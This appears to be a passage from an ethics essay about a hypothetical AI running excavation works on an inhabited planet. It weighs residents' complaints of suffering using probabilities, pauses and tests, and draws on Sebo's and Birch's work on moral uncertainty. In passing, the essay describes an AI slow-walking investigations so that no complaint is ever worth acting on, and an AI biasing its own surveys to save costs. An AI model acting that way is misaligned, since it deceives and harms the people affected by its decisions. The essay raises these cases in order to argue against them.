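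A better reply is that suspicion based on incentives applies to every party, including the AI, and not only to the residents. The AI saves 2 units whenever it concludes that a settlement isn't suffering. Suppose its own surveyors investigate a complaint with a 25% chance of being true and report that the vibration is harmless. If they would report this 90% of the time when it was harmless and 10% of the time when it was causing suffering, the probability of suffering would fall to about 4%. If their interest in the works raised that 10% to 70%, the probability would fall only to 21%, and the AI should still move the machines.

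This reply justifies the suspicion only if the AI discounts its own findings. Even then, disbelief harms the residents more, because they go on suffering if the AI disbelieves them, while the AI can carry on digging if they disbelieve it. Sebo ends his 2025 book by imagining a future in which digital minds have power over biological minds and aren't sure whether biological minds matter. He asks which principles we would want the digital minds to use. Few people would choose a principle that let the stronger party ignore whatever the weaker party said.

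The reply also doesn't remove the whole wrong, since honest residents are still believed less because of what others do. The AI can reduce the harm by separating what it believes from what it decides. For example, it can tell a settlement that it doesn't know whether the complaint is true but is moving the machines anyway.

### Pausing the works

A pause can be worthwhile even when the AI thinks a complaint is probably false. Suppose the probability of suffering is 17%, too low to justify moving the machines. The AI can pause, at a loss of 0.3 units, while it runs a test that is right 85% of the time. If the test indicates suffering, the probability rises to 53%, and the AI should move the machines. On average, pausing and testing is about 0.6 units better per complaint than doing nothing.

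The test has to be good enough to change the decision. If it were right only 55% of the time, like the trained observers who tried to spot faked pain, a positive result would raise the probability of suffering only to just under 20%. The AI would leave the machines where they were whatever the result, so it would learn nothing useful from the pause, though the residents would get some relief. A pause also lets the AI compare how wild animals, which wouldn't know its criteria, behave near the works with and without the vibration.

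Residents who only want to delay the works would gain from a pause, and might complain again each time a pause ended. The AI could set the length of each pause in advance and grant another only for new evidence. This fits Birch's advice to reach a decision and revisit it when significant new evidence emerges.

The AI could abuse delay too, by investigating while the machines keep running. If the 10 units of harm build up evenly over 100 days, moving the machines after a 50-day investigation would avert only 5 units. The probability of suffering would then have to be above 40%, not 20%, to justify moving them. By investigating slowly enough, the AI could make any complaint not worth acting on without ever rejecting it.

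What the AI does while it waits therefore matters as much as how long it waits. Birch makes two complementary proposals about unresponsive patients. Doctors should by default put off a decision to withdraw life support until the patient's condition has stabilised, provided a humane way of hastening death will be available later. Meanwhile, they should treat any sign that would indicate pain in a conscious patient as a sign of pain, and relieve it. The AI could likewise stop the vibration while it investigates and decide later whether to abandon the site. If the AI makes its decisions at a star 20 light years away, a question and its answer take 40 years, so the machines on the planet should be able to pause without permission and need permission only to resume.

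Pausing isn't always the cautious choice. If the works were holding back a flood, the AI might drown one settlement by pausing to spare another. In a drought, a settlement whose wells will run dry within a week can't wait for a month-long study. The AI should send water first and investigate later, because it can stop sending water at any time but can't bring back residents who have died of thirst.
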